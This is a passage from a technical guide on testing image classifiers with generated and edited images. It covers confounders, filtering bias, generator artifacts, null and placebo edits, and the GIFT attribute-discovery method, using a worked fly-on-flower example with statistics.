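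These examples come from specialised face editors, but general-purpose ones have similar problems. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit on portraits of 84 people, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age groups. The 20 instructions included depicting the person as a chief executive, a cleaner or a wheelchair user, and none mentioned race, skin colour or gender.

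Two vision-language models compared each of the 5,040 edited images with its original. They labelled the skin as lighter in 62% to 71% of the edits, depending on the editing model. The share was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for White people. In a separate test with 50 occupations, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-Edit shifted people towards the stereotypical gender 84% and 86% of the time.

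Human raters saw much less lightening. On a sample of 500 images, their average scores were about a third as far from "no change" as the models' scores, so the 62% to 71% may be too high. But the human ratings also differed significantly between racial groups. Someone using these editors to test whether a uniform affects a face classifier would probably also change skin tone, by different amounts for different people.

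Describing what should stay the same helps prevent unintended changes. Seo and colleagues used a model to list each person's visible features, such as skin tone, hair and nose shape, and put the list before the edit instruction. With FLUX.2-dev, this lowered the race-change score for Black portraits by 1.48 points on a five-point scale. It also weakened the requested edits by an average of 0.43 points. For the fly, a tester could describe the grey body and the four dark stripes behind the head, then check that the flower still appears.

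### Is the true object still there?

The first check is whether the image contains the requested object, because if it doesn't, its label is wrong and no other check is needed. Wiles and colleagues inspected ten generated images for each of 200 ImageNet classes. In 3.95% of the 2,000 images, the object did not match the requested label. In 1.45%, the object was also outside the right WordNet family, as when a request for an ocarina, a small wind instrument, produced a maraca.

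The average hides large differences between classes. Wiles and colleagues found that the generator systematically got one class, porcupines, wrong. Ten images are enough to notice a failure like that, but not to show that a class is reliable. If all ten are right, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%. Showing that fewer than 1% of the fly images are wrong takes about 300 images without a mistake.

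When errors are rare, it makes sense to inspect every image that the classifier got wrong, because images of the wrong object will be concentrated among them. The tester should mix in a random sample of the images it got right. This keeps the inspector from guessing the classifier's answers and reveals the opposite mistake, in which the generator drew a bee instead of a fly and the classifier called it a fly.

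Vendrow and colleagues paid crowd workers to inspect the generated images. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and marked those containing a given object, such as a golden retriever. Five workers judged each grid, and an image's score was the share of them who marked it. The study also included real ImageNet photographs, which are a useful control because workers sometimes miss the object in those too.

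Crowd workers are good at noticing when a dog is missing from an image, but an entomologist would be more reliable for insects. A crowd worker looking for "a fly" may accept a hoverfly, a bee, or a creature with a bee's long antennae and a fly's large eyes. Images of impossible insects should count as invalid, because neither "fly" nor "bee" is the correct label.

### Is the attribute there?

The next check is whether the images meant to have the attribute show it and the base images lack it. In a second task, Vendrow and colleagues had workers mark the images that showed a requested change, such as a beach or snow. The workers marked a larger share of the generated images than of the pictures from a web search.

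For larger numbers of images, they used CLIP similarity. Each image had to match two captions well enough, one for the object ("a photo of a plate") and one for the change ("a photo in the grass"). They set the two thresholds differently:

- For the object, they computed the similarity between the caption and every real photograph of that class in ImageNet's validation set. The threshold was the 20th percentile, so a generated plate had to match the word "plate" better than the worst-matching fifth of real plates.
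- For the change, they ranked the generated images by similarity and looked at a few around each of several percentiles. They chose the lowest percentile at which every image they looked at showed the change.

The second threshold ranged from 0.124 for bright sunlight to 0.259 for embroidery, so a value that works for one attribute may be useless for another. Choosing the threshold by eye is reasonable, but a small sample can easily miss failures just above it. Filtering raised the share of images that workers marked as showing the right object, and the share they marked as showing the right change.

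Another option is visual question answering, in which a vision-language model answers questions about each image. The questions can be specific, such as "Are the insect's feet touching a flower?", which makes them closer to the hypothesis than a general similarity score. But these models can overrate edits. In Seo and colleagues' sample of 500 images, the models rated the success of the edits 0.5 to 0.9 points higher than people did on the five-point scale. They also ranked FLUX.2-dev slightly ahead of Qwen-Image-Edit, while people preferred Qwen-Image-Edit.

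A tester can measure how lenient the model's answers are by having people answer the same questions for a few hundred images. The tester should give the model one image at a time, without the prompt that produced it, because the prompt suggests the answer.

All these checks would have passed the images of empty plates, because those images do show a plate in the grass.

### How filtering changes the result

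Removing bad images also changes which good images remain. These are some of the thresholds that Vendrow and colleagues used, with the share of images that passed both tests:

| Words added to the prompt | CLIP threshold for the change | Images kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (base images) | – | 92.6% |
| "in the grass" | 0.127 | 80.3% |
| "and a flower" | 0.148 | 61.9% |
| "in the rain" | 0.173 | 48.3% |
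| "orange" | 0.216 | 41.0% |
| "person and a" | 0.181 | 29.9% |

The object test is designed so that a fifth of real photographs would fail it, but only 7.4% of the base images did. The generated objects therefore fit their class names better than the objects in ImageNet's photographs do. This agrees with the impression that generated objects are unusually typical, and the filter makes them even more so.

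The filter also removes more than a third of the images with a flower but few of the base images they are compared with. Some of the rejected images lack a flower or the main object. Others may show both, but in a cluttered scene where the object is hard to see.

Suppose that petals partly hide the fly in 40% of the flower images. The classifier fails on 15% of those and on 4% of the rest, for an overall failure rate of 8.4%. If the filter discards every image in which the fly is partly hidden, the measured rate is 4%. If the classifier also fails on 4% of the base images, the tester will conclude that flowers have no effect, even though flowers can cause errors by hiding the insect.

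Using the same filter for both sets doesn't solve this. The problem is greatest when the classifier under test is also built on CLIP, because the filter then tends to remove the images that the classifier is likely to misclassify. It is safer to report the failure rates before and after filtering. If the conclusion depends on the filter, the tester should label more images by hand.

Filtering can even remove whole classes. Vendrow and colleagues excluded any class with fewer than five images left for a given change, and they measured the base accuracy on the same remaining classes. The result therefore applies only to objects that the generator can draw with that change. Classifiers may fail on exactly the unusual combinations that it cannot draw.

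### Did anything else change?

This is the hardest check because the tester may not know what to look for. With newly generated images, two comparisons are useful: images with the attribute against the base images, and the base images against real photographs. In the plate study, only the second comparison would have exposed the problem, because Stable Diffusion's plates were empty both with and without grass.

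Someone who doesn't know the prompts should make both comparisons and describe how the groups differ. A captioning model could do a first pass, but it may leave out the detail that matters. Wiles and colleagues show an image of a crayfish that the classifier mistook for a chainlink fence. They could easily see why from the picture, but the caption mentioned only details such as the animal's orange colour, its two antennae and the way it faced the camera.

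With edited photographs, the tester can subtract one version from the other and display the difference at each pixel. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) presents the original, the edited image and this difference map side by side. In one example, the map shows that the edit changed a watermark but not the feature that should decide the class.

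*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) turns the map into an automatic check. It requires a mask M that is 1 where the features that should determine the class are and −1 everywhere else. The check computes

score = Σ M · |original − edited|

over all pixels. A positive score means that most of the change fell on those features, and a negative score means that most of it fell elsewhere.

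For the fly, M could be 1 where the flower should appear and −1 everywhere else, so that a positive score suggests a well-placed edit. But the score can be positive even when the edit does serious damage. Suppose the flower covers 20% of the picture and the fly 5%, and the editor changes both by an average of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rest of the picture by 0.01. The score, averaged over all pixels, is 0.06 − 0.015 − 0.0075, or about 0.04, so the edit passes even though the editor has completely redrawn the fly. The fly should therefore have its own mask and its own limit on how much it can change.

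Pixel differences are also a poor measure of changes in meaning. If the whole picture moves slightly to the left, the map shows a difference at every edge although nothing important has changed. Conversely, a small total change can involve several features. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) give the example of a face that a classifier places halfway between "smiling" and "serious". Faint changes to a combination of unrelated pixels could change the classifier's answer. They argue that a clear change to the mouth alone would be a better explanation, even if it alters the picture more.

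For faces, researchers can count how many attributes changed by running an attribute classifier on both versions of the image and comparing its predictions, or by having people annotate the attributes. But the classifier may have learned the same correlations as the editor. If it associates makeup with being female, it may predict a change of gender when only the makeup has changed.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies* avoids this problem by using as its judge a second network trained on data without the suspect correlation. The researchers could do this because they had created the correlation artificially. In the fly test, training such a judge would require many photographs of flies and bees in which both sit on flowers equally often. Anyone who has such photographs could also use them to test the original classifier.

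### Checking that the intended feature moved

A changed answer may have nothing to do with the feature that the editor was supposed to change. Bender, Kunz and colleagues check for this by running each edited image back through the network that represents images as a list of features, and they count a changed answer only if the intended feature moved in the requested direction.

The researchers tried this on a classifier that tells fireboats from lifeboats, after arranging its training data so that water jets indicated the class. For the water-jet feature, a simplified copy of the classifier predicted 444 changed answers. When the researchers generated the images, the real classifier changed its answer on 109, and the feature had changed as intended in 92 of those. In the other 17, about one in six, the answer changed without the intended change to the feature. Another feature, which an automatic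 tool had labelled "hertfordshire", went from 309 predicted changes to 4 confirmed ones. Without the images and the check, it would have ranked as the second most important feature.

This check still can't show that the rest of the image stayed the same. "Tracks" was one of the top features for a classifier of freight cars and passenger cars, with 40 confirmed changes. Many of these edits changed the whole scene instead of adding rails to it. The result was often a view down a track with no car on it, which the classifier labeled a freight car.

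The image of an empty track does reveal an association, but it has no correct label and can't show that tracks make the classifier misclassify a passenger car. Real photographs suggest that this rarely happens, since the classifier misclassified only 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks, and 1 of 28 freight cars. Checking each image for the car before checking it for tracks would have removed many of the misleading images.

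### Testing the suspected confounder by itself

The best way to check a suspected side effect is to test it separately. Vendrow and colleagues did this by generating images of empty plates without mentioning grass. If the suspected feature causes the errors even when the original attribute is absent, it can explain at least part of the first result.

To find out how much is left for the original attribute, the tester can label the images that already exist. In the fly example, an entomologist would sort them into hoverflies and houseflies and compare flower with leaf within each species. The overall effect is then

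Σ P(z) · [r(flower, z) − r(leaf, z)]

where P(z) is the share of each species among the flies that matter to the user. With the invented numbers above, both differences are zero, so the apparent effect of 10 points disappears.

This calculation needs enough images of every combination. If the generator never produces a hoverfly on a leaf, there is nothing to compare, and the tester must request that combination explicitly or edit a photograph of a hoverfly. The calculation also corrects only for features that someone has thought of and can recognise in the images.

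The comparison should include side effects that the flower causes. If petals hide a fly's legs, comparing only flies with visible legs would remove part of the effect under study.

The classifier may rely on something more specific than food, such as the look of a cooked meal. Vendrow and colleagues also generated plates with blueberries in the ImageNet style, and accuracy again fell sharply, even though these plates held food. Plates of pasta, whole fruit and folded napkins, all on the same table, would be a good next test.

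## Ruling out generator artifacts

An image editor that replaces the leaf under a fly with a flower can also leave generator artifacts, traces of the generation process that a classifier may react to even when people can't see them. The tester would then attribute the resulting errors to the flower when the artifacts caused them.

Generator artifacts are the worst problem when one side of the comparison is an untouched photograph. If both sets of images are newly generated, an artifact that affects them equally cancels out in the difference between their failure rates. The artifact won't cancel out if the attribute makes it stronger, for instance if the generator draws petals less faithfully than leaves.

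### What the process leaves behind

Most diffusion editors use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses the picture before editing and decompresses it afterward. This process loses some detail even when no edit is made. *Déjà-VAE* (2026), a paper on consistent image editing, measured the loss for several versions of Stable Diffusion and for FLUX.2. The reconstructions had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28 to 37 decibels relative to the input, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4 to 10 brightness levels per pixel on a 256-level scale.

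The lost detail is mostly fine texture. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed ImageNet photographs through three autoencoders, trained classifiers on the results and tested them on untouched photographs. Accuracy was 70% to 71%, compared with 73% after training on the originals. When they filtered the images to keep only fine detail, accuracy fell from 52% to about 37%. When they kept only smooth shapes and colours, it fell by less than two points. A fly's hairs and wing veins are fine detail, so an edit could blur the parts that distinguish it from a bee.

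That experiment trained on damaged images and tested on intact ones, the reverse of an editing test. *Pathology Image Compression with Pre-trained Autoencoders* (2025) compared results on original images and images reconstructed by an autoencoder, using a task that sorts tissue patches into nine types. The score fell from 96.3 to 94.4 with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and adapting the autoencoder to pathology images brought it back to 95.7. A tester can remove much of this difference by passing the unedited photographs through the same autoencoder, so that the edited and unedited images have lost the same kind of detail.

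File formats can cause a similar mismatch. *Déjà VAE* (2026), a paper on detecting generated images, describes a test collection whose real images are JPEGs and whose generated images are PNGs. JPEG compression leaves traces, so the researchers re-saved every image as a JPEG at the same quality. The fly test needs the same precaution, and both versions of each photograph should have the same resolution.

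Other artifacts affect the whole scene, and they can make generated images easier or harder for a model than real photographs. Generators tend to put a clean, well-lit subject in the middle of the picture, and Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that classifiers trained on real photographs recognise images from newer generators better than those from older ones. *What's in Common?* (2025) tested whether multimodal models could identify the objects that several scenes share, and the models generally did worse on synthetic scenes. One possible reason is the scenes' unusual backgrounds and object sizes, such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control. *AIGCs Confuse AI Too* (2024) found that vision-language models hallucinated more on synthetic images than on natural ones. The tester therefore has to measure the effect for the model and generator at hand.

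### The null edit

If the classifier's answer changes after a null edit, which asks for no relevant change, the attribute can't be the reason.

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, derived three requirements from Judea Pearl's definition of counterfactuals. Composition requires that an intervention that changes nothing (a null edit) returns the original image. Reversibility requires that undoing a change restores the original, and effectiveness requires that the requested change happens. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) measures composition by repeating the null edit several times and calculating how much the image has changed.

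In a test of model errors, a reconstruction's effect on the classifier's outputs matters more than its distance from the original image. In *PRISM* (2025), a classifier's outputs hardly changed when an editor for medical images reconstructed a picture without editing it. However, the editor reproduced small lettering badly, which would matter for a classifier that had learned to use hospital markers. One classifier's stability therefore doesn't show that an editor is safe for another.

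*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* measures the size of the effect for a recent image editor and a recent vision-language model. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to decide whether a sentence follows from a picture, contradicts it or does neither. The editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, produced two versions of each of 500 pictures, one with an object removed and one for which it was instructed to preserve the content. The researchers then compared the model's answers for these versions with its answers for the originals.

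| How the model answered | Answers changed by the null edit | Answers changed by removing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then explanation | 3.6% | 9.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 8.0% | 13.8% |

Removing an object had a clearly larger effect than the null edit (p < 0.001 for the shift in the model's probabilities). But the null edit changed more than a third as many answers as the removal did, and more than half as many when the model reasoned first. The difference between the two edits is 5.8 points in both rows. The model may be less stable when it reasons first because a small change early in its reasoning can alter everything after it. Running the unedited picture twice would show how much of the 8% would occur without any edit.

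These are changed answers, which can be corrections as well as new errors. A null edit that barely changes accuracy, as in LANCE, may still cause new errors and corrections that cancel out.

### The 200 photographs again

In the worked example, adding a flower lowered accuracy by 9 points. Suppose the tester now uses the editor to redraw the leaf in each original photograph exactly as it is, and the classifier gets 168 of the redrawn photographs right.

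| Version of the photographs | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 174 of 200 | 87% |
| Null edit (leaf redrawn) | 168 of 200 | 84% |
| Flower added | 156 of 200 | 78% |

The null edit lowers accuracy by 3 points, which leaves 6 points of the 9-point drop to attribute to the flower. The 3-point estimate is uncertain. If it came from 13 new errors and 7 corrections, the 95% interval would run from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of 7.

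A better test compares the flower version of each photograph with its null version. Suppose the model gets 20 photographs wrong only with the flower and 8 wrong only with the redrawn leaf. The exact McNemar test gives p ≈ 0.036, and the 95% interval for the flower's effect is about 1 to 11 percentage points. This is much weaker evidence than the original result (p ≈ 0.0014), so a tester who expects a sizeable artifact should plan for more photographs.

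This comparison assumes that the editor introduces as many artifacts when it redraws a leaf as when it draws a flower. The null edit should therefore use the same editor, settings and mask as the real edit, and go through the same checks. An instruction that lets the editor return the photograph almost unchanged is too weak a control.

### Editing something irrelevant

Even a good null edit can't rule out that the classifier reacts to any visible change around the fly. To check this, the tester can replace the leaf with a different leaf. If that caused a 5-point drop, only 4 of the 9 points in the example would be specific to flowers.

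*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows how much the choice of control matters. Its system suggests attributes based on a classifier's mistakes and tests each by adding or removing it. The test images included birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds and cars in city or country scenes. At first, an attribute passed if changing it moved the classifier's score more than a slight blur or brightness change did.

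Alavi then ran the same test on placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type or moving a watermark instead of removing it. The test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30. Alavi then added a rule that an edit must also have a larger effect than a placebo. Under this rule, the test confirmed none of another 64 placebo comparisons, compared with 14 under the old rule. All 34 real edits from the first round still passed. Alavi chose the stricter rule after seeing the first results, but the second set of placebos is good evidence that it works.

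The weak control failed partly because of how the system chose its images. It added attributes to the images with the lowest scores and removed them from those with the highest. Almost any large change moves such extreme scores back towards the average, but a slight blur is too small to have this effect.

A control edit can also change the attribute being tested. Alavi's null edit for a generative editor redrew a region from a description of what it already showed. In the car scenes, this switched the background between city and country in more than a fifth of cases and changed the object next to the car in about 68%, nearly as often as the real edits did (69% to 73%). Subtracting the effect of such a null edit would remove part of the effect the tester wants to measure. In the fly test, someone should check the redrawn leaves for flowers before using them as a control.

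### Failure rates on generated and real images

When a test uses newly generated images, there is no original to compare them with. The closest substitute is to compare the classifier's failure rate on plain generated images with its rate on ordinary photographs. Wiles and colleagues report both for their three main classes:

| Class | Failures on generated images | Failures on ImageNet test photographs |
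|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | 16% |
| Fly | 0.48% | 8% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | 18% |

The differences look very large, 145-fold for the cats, but the two columns may not use the same rule for counting errors. Wiles and colleagues used their lenient top-three rule for the generated images. They give no rule for the ImageNet figures, which look more like first-guess errors, since networks of this kind get the first guess wrong on about a quarter of ImageNet photographs. ImageNet's standard test set has only 50 photographs per class, so the 16% for cats is probably 8 photographs. Some of the "failures" among the flies may be wrong labels.

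The generated images are probably more typical, as Wiles and colleagues suggest, but the table can't show how large the effect is. Anyone repeating the comparison should apply the same rule to both sets.

Generated images can also show the varieties within a class in the wrong proportions, as with the nine blue crayfish in 100 images. Given the small sample, the true share of blue crayfish the generator produces is probably between 4% and 16%, far above the estimated 1 in 10,000 in nature.

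To see how this could distort a failure rate, suppose the classifier fails on 5% of blue crayfish and 0.5% of the rest. With 9% blue animals, the overall failure rate would be

0.09 × 5% + 0.91 × 0.5% ≈ 0.9%

The measured rate would be 0.5% with the natural share of blue animals, so the blue animals would nearly double it. Weighting each colour by its share among the photographs that users will submit would correct this. That share may be well above 1 in 10,000 for blue crayfish, because people are especially likely to photograph them.

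### Repeating the test elsewhere

An artifact of one generator should disappear, or at least change, when another generator makes the images. Wiles and colleagues used the phrases they had found with Imagen to make 30 images per prompt with DALL·E 2, an OpenAI model. They also collected 30 photographs for each description from Google Image Search. The table shows how often the classifier gave the expected wrong label.

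| Source | Wrong label | Without the attribute | With the attribute | p (Fisher's exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | Fly as "bee" | 0 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0.002 |
| DALL·E 2 | Crayfish as "chainlink fence" | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0.11 |
| Web photographs | Fly as "bee" | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0.49 |
| Web photographs | Crayfish as "chainlink fence" | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0.11 |

The p-values are easy to check. If all k errors fall in one of two groups of n images, then

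p = 2 × C(n, k) / C(2n, k)

If the flower made no difference, the probability that all nine errors on the DALL·E 2 flies would land in the same group is 2 × C(30, 9) / C(60, 9) ≈ 0.002. With only two errors, it would be about one half.

The bee result with DALL·E 2 is therefore strong evidence that Imagen's own artifacts did not create the association, but it leaves the size of the effect uncertain. The classifier labelled 30% of DALL·E 2's flies on flowers "bee", compared with about 0.6% of Imagen's when Wiles and colleagues counted first guesses. It also recognised only 18 of DALL·E 2's 30 plain flies. DALL·E 2 may have drawn stranger or more bee-like flies, which someone who knows insects could check.

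With Stable Diffusion, the net again increased the number of failures for the crayfish, from 4 to 16 (p ≈ 0.002). The flower had no clear effect for the flies, where failures rose only from 1 to 2.

Each of the two photograph results is weak alone, but both go in the predicted direction. If neither attribute mattered, the chance of all six errors falling on the predicted side would be 0.246 × 0.056, or about 1.4%. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives p ≈ 0.03. This is moderate evidence that at least one of the attributes found with Imagen also matters in real photographs, though it doesn't show which.

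A larger check by Wiles and colleagues, which tested five ResNet-50 networks on web photographs, points the same way. The expected error occurred in only six of 36 cases, and in all six it was more common with the attribute. If the attributes had no effect, all six would change in the same direction about 3% of the time. The share of robins labelled "hummingbird" rose from 1.1% to 10.3% when the bird was flying, which is convincing even by itself (p ≈ 0.01 if each network saw 100 photographs). The share of chameleons labelled "agama", another kind of lizard, rose from 1.7% to 4.4%, which is not convincing by itself.

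Different generators aren't fully independent, because they learned from similar web photographs. If people mostly photograph hoverflies on flowers, both Imagen and DALL·E 2 may draw them there. *VIGNETTE* (2025), a study of social bias in vision-language models, used images made with FLUX, then repeated part of the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and found similar patterns. A quirk of FLUX is therefore an unlikely explanation, but two generators can share a stereotype. *VIGNETTE* describes fully separating generator artifacts from model behaviour as an open problem.

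### Retrieving real photographs

Searching for photographs by hand soon becomes tedious. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, describe AdaVision, a tool that makes it faster:

1. A user types a description, such as "stop sign".
2. CLIP finds matching pictures in LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion web images with captions.
3. The tested model processes them, and the user marks a few results as passed, failed or off-topic.
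4. The next search combines the description with the pictures that failed, so it returns more like them.
5. When the user has explored a group, the language model GPT-3 suggests new descriptions to try.

In a study with 40 participants, people found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool as with a version that searched only by description. These searches can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the participants were looking for failures on purpose. Gao and colleagues therefore searched the collection again for each of 30 descriptions, using only the text. They left out every picture the participants had already seen and labelled the first 50 that matched.

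ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, failed on 28% of these pictures, compared with 1.3% for plain descriptions such as "a photo of a banana". Captions that the Domino algorithm wrote for clusters of errors predicted failures much less well, with failure rates of 7% to 9%. Pictures that matched the AdaVision descriptions had a failure rate of 27% in a LAION-5B sample, and the rate was still 23% on a second source, Google Images.

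The same model failed on 11% of ImageNet's photographs of these classes, compared with 1.3% for plain descriptions. Part of the gap comes from a stricter rule for ImageNet, under which naming another object in the picture counted as a failure. A search also returns the pictures that best match the words, and these are likely to be unusually typical. Low baseline failure rates are therefore not limited to generated images.

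For the fly, a tester could retrieve photographs for "fly on a flower" and "fly on a leaf", discard the off-topic ones and compare the failure rates. Gao and colleagues warn that CLIP searches get worse as descriptions become more complex, especially when they involve relations between objects, and that the method may not suit specialised fields such as medicine. Retrieved photographs have no generator artifacts, but they reintroduce the problem of hoverflies and close-ups. Editing avoids that problem but can introduce artifacts, so if both tests find the effect, neither weakness alone can easily explain it.

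### When the tools share a component

CLIP can enter a test at several points. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use its text model to encode prompts, many filters use its similarity scores, AdaVision uses it to search for images, and some classifiers under test are CLIP models. In LANCE, CLIP both filtered the edited images and served as one of the classifiers. If the filter discarded good edits because CLIP scored them wrongly, CLIP's measured drop of 8 points is too small.

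Alavi's results show how this could happen. On standard images of land birds and water birds, CLIP's accuracy was only 71% for the worst combination of bird and background. A CLIP filter that checks whether the bird is still there will tend to reject valid images of that combination, which are the ones that would show that the tested classifier relies on the background.

A shared weakness can also let bad images through. Alavi trained a network to make edits that changed a classifier's answer while CLIP still recognised the animal. For cats and dogs, it replaced 70% to 99% of the picture with stripes and green texture, and CLIP accepted about three quarters of the results. This is a worst case, because ordinary editing models aren't trained to fool CLIP.

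A different kind of checker can still miss changes to the main object. Alavi also tried InstructPix2Pix, an older instruction editor, with the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL as the judge. Between 39% and 81% of the edits that the judge accepted had altered the main object, depending on the dataset. Pasting the original object back into the picture reduced this to zero. For the fly, copying the original insect's pixels into every edited photograph is likewise more dependable than using a model to check whether the insect has changed.

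The generator, the filter and the tested model should come from different families where possible. Human labels are still a useful check, because most of these models learned from overlapping sets of web photographs.

### Staged photographs

Taking new photographs, as Vendrow and colleagues did in their small plate experiment, avoids the generator, the filter and the search model. A tester could photograph a housefly pinned to a leaf and then to a flower, using the same camera, distance and lamp. Each setup gives one pair of photographs.

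The drawback is that staging can take many pairs. For p < 0.05, the exact McNemar test needs at least six pairs in which the classifier's result changes, all in the same direction. If the flower caused new errors in 12% of arrangements and corrected none, about 50 arrangements would be needed to expect six such pairs. A bee error that occurs in 0.7% of images would take more than 800. Staging is therefore practical for confirming large effects. It works best with several flies and several kinds of flower, since 50 pictures of one fly on one daisy could reflect something peculiar to that fly.

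## Which hypotheses drawn from captions survived testing

Two studies, GIFT and SpuriVerse, tested many hypotheses drawn from written descriptions on generated images and reported which ones passed. In GIFT, Zablocki and colleagues tried to identify what image classifiers base their decisions on. SpuriVerse started from questions about images that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, had answered wrongly. The GIFT figures below come from the study's 2024 version, which was revised and published in a journal in 2026.

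### Describing a change instead of an image

GIFT explains a classifier's decisions in general, whether they are right or wrong. It works in five stages:

1. For each of a set of images, a generator looks for a small, meaningful change that flips the classifier's answer. The original and the changed image form a counterfactual pair.
2. A captioning model compares the two images and describes what changed, for example that a small blue block became cyan.
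3. A language model reads all these change captions, together with the direction in which each answer flipped, and proposes general rules. It knows the two classes only as 0 and 1.
4. A vision-language model checks which images contain each proposed attribute, and a correlation filter discards the weakest proposals. An image editor then adds or removes the remaining attributes, and CaCE measures how often the classifier's decision changes as a result.
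5. The user combines promising attributes and tests the combinations in the same way.

A change caption, unlike an ordinary caption, describes only the differences between two images that the classifier treats differently. At least one of those differences must have affected the classifier's output.

A single pair can fit more than one explanation, so the language model has to find one that fits several pairs. For example, if turning a red metal ball brown flips the classifier's answer, the classifier may be responding to red objects, red metal objects or brown objects. Three pairs were usually enough in simple scenes, but street scenes needed about 20 because their captions also mentioned brighter dashboards, darker skies and changes that had not happened.

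The first stage uses the classifier's internal weights to find the change. GIFT therefore doesn't work on a commercial model that only returns answers.

### Directed information

The correlation filter saves computing time, because asking whether a picture contains glasses is much cheaper than editing glasses in or out. It uses a measure called directed information (DI):

DI(c, y) = I(c; y) / H(c)

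H(c) = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

I(c; y) = Σ p(c, y) log [p(c, y) / (p(c) · p(y))]

Here c records whether an image contains the attribute, y is the classifier's answer and p is a share of the images. The entropy, H(c), measures how uncertain we are about whether a random image has the attribute. It is zero if all or none of the images have it and highest if half do. The mutual information, I(c; y), is how much knowing the classifier's answer reduces that uncertainty. DI is therefore the percentage of the uncertainty that the answer removes, from 0 to 100%.

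Suppose a classifier labels 100 of 200 insect photographs "bee", and 100 of the 200 show a flower. If 70 of the photographs labeled "bee" show a flower and 30 do not, DI is only 12%, although the association is strong. If all 100 photographs labeled "bee" show a flower, DI is 100%.

Rare attributes tend to get low DI scores. If only 10 of the 200 photographs show a flower and the classifier labels all 10 "bee", DI is 18%. A strict filter could discard such an attribute even though the classifier gives the same answer whenever the attribute appears. DI also has no sign, so an attribute associated with "bee" scores the same as one associated equally strongly with "not bee".

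### Hidden rules in simple scenes

Zablocki and colleagues first tried GIFT on classifiers whose rules they knew. They used computer-rendered scenes in the style of CLEVR, a dataset of metal and rubber cubes, spheres and cylinders in various colours. Each classifier learned one rule, such as whether the scene contained a yellow rubber object. Six rules and two types of network gave 12 classifiers, all at least 96% accurate.

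A trial succeeded if the true rule had the highest CaCE after the first four stages. This happened for 11 of the 12 classifiers. The remaining classifier's rule was "red metal object", but the language model generated only "red object" (CaCE 43%) and "metal object" (12%). Combining the two by hand gave the true rule, with a CaCE of 62%.

The researchers left out rules about shape and size because their captioning model couldn't describe changes in either. The success rate therefore applies only to rules about attributes the model can describe.

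These are the results for four of the classifiers, with the true rule first in each group:

| True rule | Proposed attribute | CaCE | DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyan object (ResNet) | Cyan object | 62.2% | 96.8% |
| | Cyan metal object | 50.9% | 26.0% |
| | Cyan rubber object | 47.6% | 31.2% |
| Metal object (ResNet) | Metal object | 24.2% | 88.9% |
| | Red object | 8.6% | 0.2% |
| Yellow rubber object (ViT) | Yellow rubber object | 71.7% | 51.2% |
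| | Yellow object | 49.0% | 42.4% |
| Red metal object (ViT) | Red metal object | 70.7% | 63.2% |
| | Red object | 43.4% | 40.1% |
| | Rubber object | 8.6% | 1.3% |

Zablocki and colleagues describe the test by editing as critical for finding the right rule. But the true rule also had the highest DI in all 11 successful trials, so filtering by DI alone, which takes less compute, would have found it without any edits. This is probably because the objects in these scenes are placed largely at random. A red object is then no more likely than a blue one to appear beside a metal cube, so few attributes can look important merely because they accompany the real cause.

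The trials are more useful for showing how to read CaCE. One classifier's whole rule was "metal object", yet that hypothesis scored only 24%, probably because scenes often contain several metal objects and removing some of them leaves the rule satisfied. In another trial, "cyan metal object" scored 51% even though it was too narrow, because adding a cyan metal object also adds a cyan object. A hypothesis can therefore have a low CaCE even if it is the full explanation, or a high one when it is only partly right.

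"Rubber object" should have had no effect on the red-metal classifier, but it scored 8.6%. Chance, imperfect edits and the unsigned form of CaCE could all have contributed. This result is a reason to be cautious about effects below 10%, at least with this editor.

### The "old" face classifier

In photographs of people, attributes tend to occur together. Someone with a receding hairline is more likely to have wrinkles and grey hair, so all three could correlate with the answer "old" even if the classifier used only one of them.

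Zablocki and colleagues tested a classifier that labels celebrity portraits "young" or "old". The language model proposed 27 attributes, including unexpected ones such as a detailed background and a low camera angle. Seven went on to the editing test, which used 100 faces that the classifier called "young" and 100 that it called "old".

| Attribute | CaCE | DI |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 10.5% | 16.5% |
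| Wrinkles around eyes | 9.0% | 20.7% |
| Wrinkles on forehead | 8.5% | 26.4% |
| Receding hairline | 6.5% | 29.9% |
| Drooping eyelids | 5.5% | 15.4% |
| Grey hair | 4.5% | 12.3% |
| Neck wrinkles | 3.0% | 28.1% |

Receding hairline had the strongest correlation with "old" but only the fourth-largest effect, while glasses ranked fifth by correlation and first by effect. Across all seven attributes, the rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero, so the correlations did not help predict which edits would change the answer.

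The order within the CaCE column is less certain. With 200 faces, 6.5% is a net change of 13 decisions and 10.5% is a net change of 21. If we treat the two tests as independent and assume that all the changes went in one direction, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.5 to 9.5 percentage points, so chance alone could have put glasses ahead of hairlines.

The image editor may also draw glasses more reliably than hairlines. If its hairline edits succeeded only 62% as often as its glasses edits, and failed edits had no effect, the two attributes themselves would have equal effects. The 2024 version doesn't report success rates for individual attributes or results for a null edit.

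The combinations provide better evidence that glasses matter:

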